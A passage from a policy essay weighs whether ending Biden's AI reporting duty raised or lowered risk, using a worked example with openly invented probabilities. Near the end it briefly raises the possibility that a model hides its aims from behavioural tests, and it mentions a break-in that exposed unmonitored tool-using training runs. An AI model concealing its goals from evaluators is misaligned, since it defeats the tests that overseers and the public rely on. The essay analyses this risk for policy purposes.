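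This argument is persuasive about the duty itself, but it leaves out the effect of the government's attitude, which Anthropic mentioned when it explained its weaker promises. It also assumes that Biden's rules would have stayed as they were. Officials receiving quarterly reports might have asked Congress for stronger powers once models became more dangerous, with more evidence to support the request.

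### The case that risk rose

Those who think the turn was dangerous can point first to lost time. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), a new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report in October 2026 on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and asked for ways to report incidents. Biden's order had dealt with the same three dangers in 2023. If the Commerce Department had kept its reporting system, officials would have had almost two more years of experience with it.

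Kraus was more concerned about trust between countries. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions, and their officials had discussed AI in Geneva. The United States had introduced a United Nations resolution on AI that 193 countries, including China, supported. Kraus thought such efforts had fizzled or lost priority under Trump, and that governments might face an emergency without the trust and shared arrangements they needed. The administration did not begin preparing a hotline with China for AI incidents until September 2026.

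It is uncertain how much these talks would have achieved. China had declined to sign the ministers' statement on risk thresholds at Seoul while Biden was president, and General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Some cooperation also survived, including a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China. But talks can be useful even without a treaty, because officials who already know whom to call can respond faster to an attack that neither government intended. The loss of contact therefore probably raised the risk somewhat, even if no agreement on limits was close.

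### The case that risk fell

The opposite argument is that somebody was going to build models with dangerous abilities, and if American companies built them first, they could give them to defenders before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Leading Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind closed models in hacking, which gave defenders time to repair software.

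But a benefit counts in favour of the turn only if the turn produced it. American companies were already ahead in 2024, and sending reports to the Commerce Department would hardly have slowed them. Defenders would probably have had most of those months without the turn. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China may even have shortened the American lead.

A lead is also of little use if a rival can steal it. Abiri cites a scenario in which leaked weights erase a developer's advantage in safety. Anthropic quoted the research organisation RAND as saying that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A government that wanted to protect the American lead would have had good reason to require stronger security from developers. The turn might still reduce risk if new data centres lead to much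 better defences, but that benefit is mostly still to come.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Much of this disagreement comes down to what would have happened if Biden's duty had remained in force. Imagine a model with a dangerous ability, and three chances:

- *R*, the chance that the duty reveals the danger to officials who would otherwise have missed it;
- *A*, the chance that someone then acts;
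- *W*, the chance that the action works.

The chance that the duty prevents the harm is *R* × *A* × *W*, where each chance assumes that the previous step succeeded. All the numbers below are invented.

| Assumption | *R* | *A* | *W* | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 50% | 60% | 9% |
| Companies already share most results | 5% | 50% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Officials have a clear power to act | 30% | 90% | 60% | 16.2% |
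| A similar model is already free to download | 30% | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| Everything favours the duty | 80% | 90% | 90% | 64.8% |
| Nothing favours the duty | 5% | 20% | 20% | 0.2% |

If the model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe without the duty, then in the starting case the duty removes 9% of that risk, lowering it to 1.82%. Ending the duty would have added 0.18 percentage points, or about one extra catastrophe for every 556 such models. It would have added about 1.3 points under the assumptions most favourable to the duty, and almost nothing under the least favourable.

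Because the chances multiply, one very low number can keep the benefit small however high the other two are. Giving officials more power does little good if they never learn of the danger. In the starting case, raising *R* from 30% to 60% doubles the benefit, but if *R* is 5%, officials prevent only 5% of the harm even if they are certain to act and their action always works.

Someone who thinks safety rules are dangerous could argue that complying with the duty delayed a model that defenders needed. If that delay added 0.05 points of risk, the net benefit in the starting case would fall from 0.18 to 0.13 points. If it added more than 0.18 points, ending the duty would have made the world safer. This is a serious objection to a law that requires months of official review, but a much weaker one to Biden's duty, which let a company release a model while officials were still reading its report.

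The real value of *R* probably varied widely between dangers. For hacking, it was low at Anthropic and OpenAI because officials were already testing their models. It could have been higher at a company that ran good tests but kept the results to itself, and close to zero at a company that ran no tests.

If Seth and Sankarapu are right that behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden aim, *R* would be low everywhere for hidden aims. An honest company could then have sent the government a reassuring report about a dangerous model. The Hugging Face break-in exposed a simpler gap in what OpenAI could report, because before the break-in it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools.
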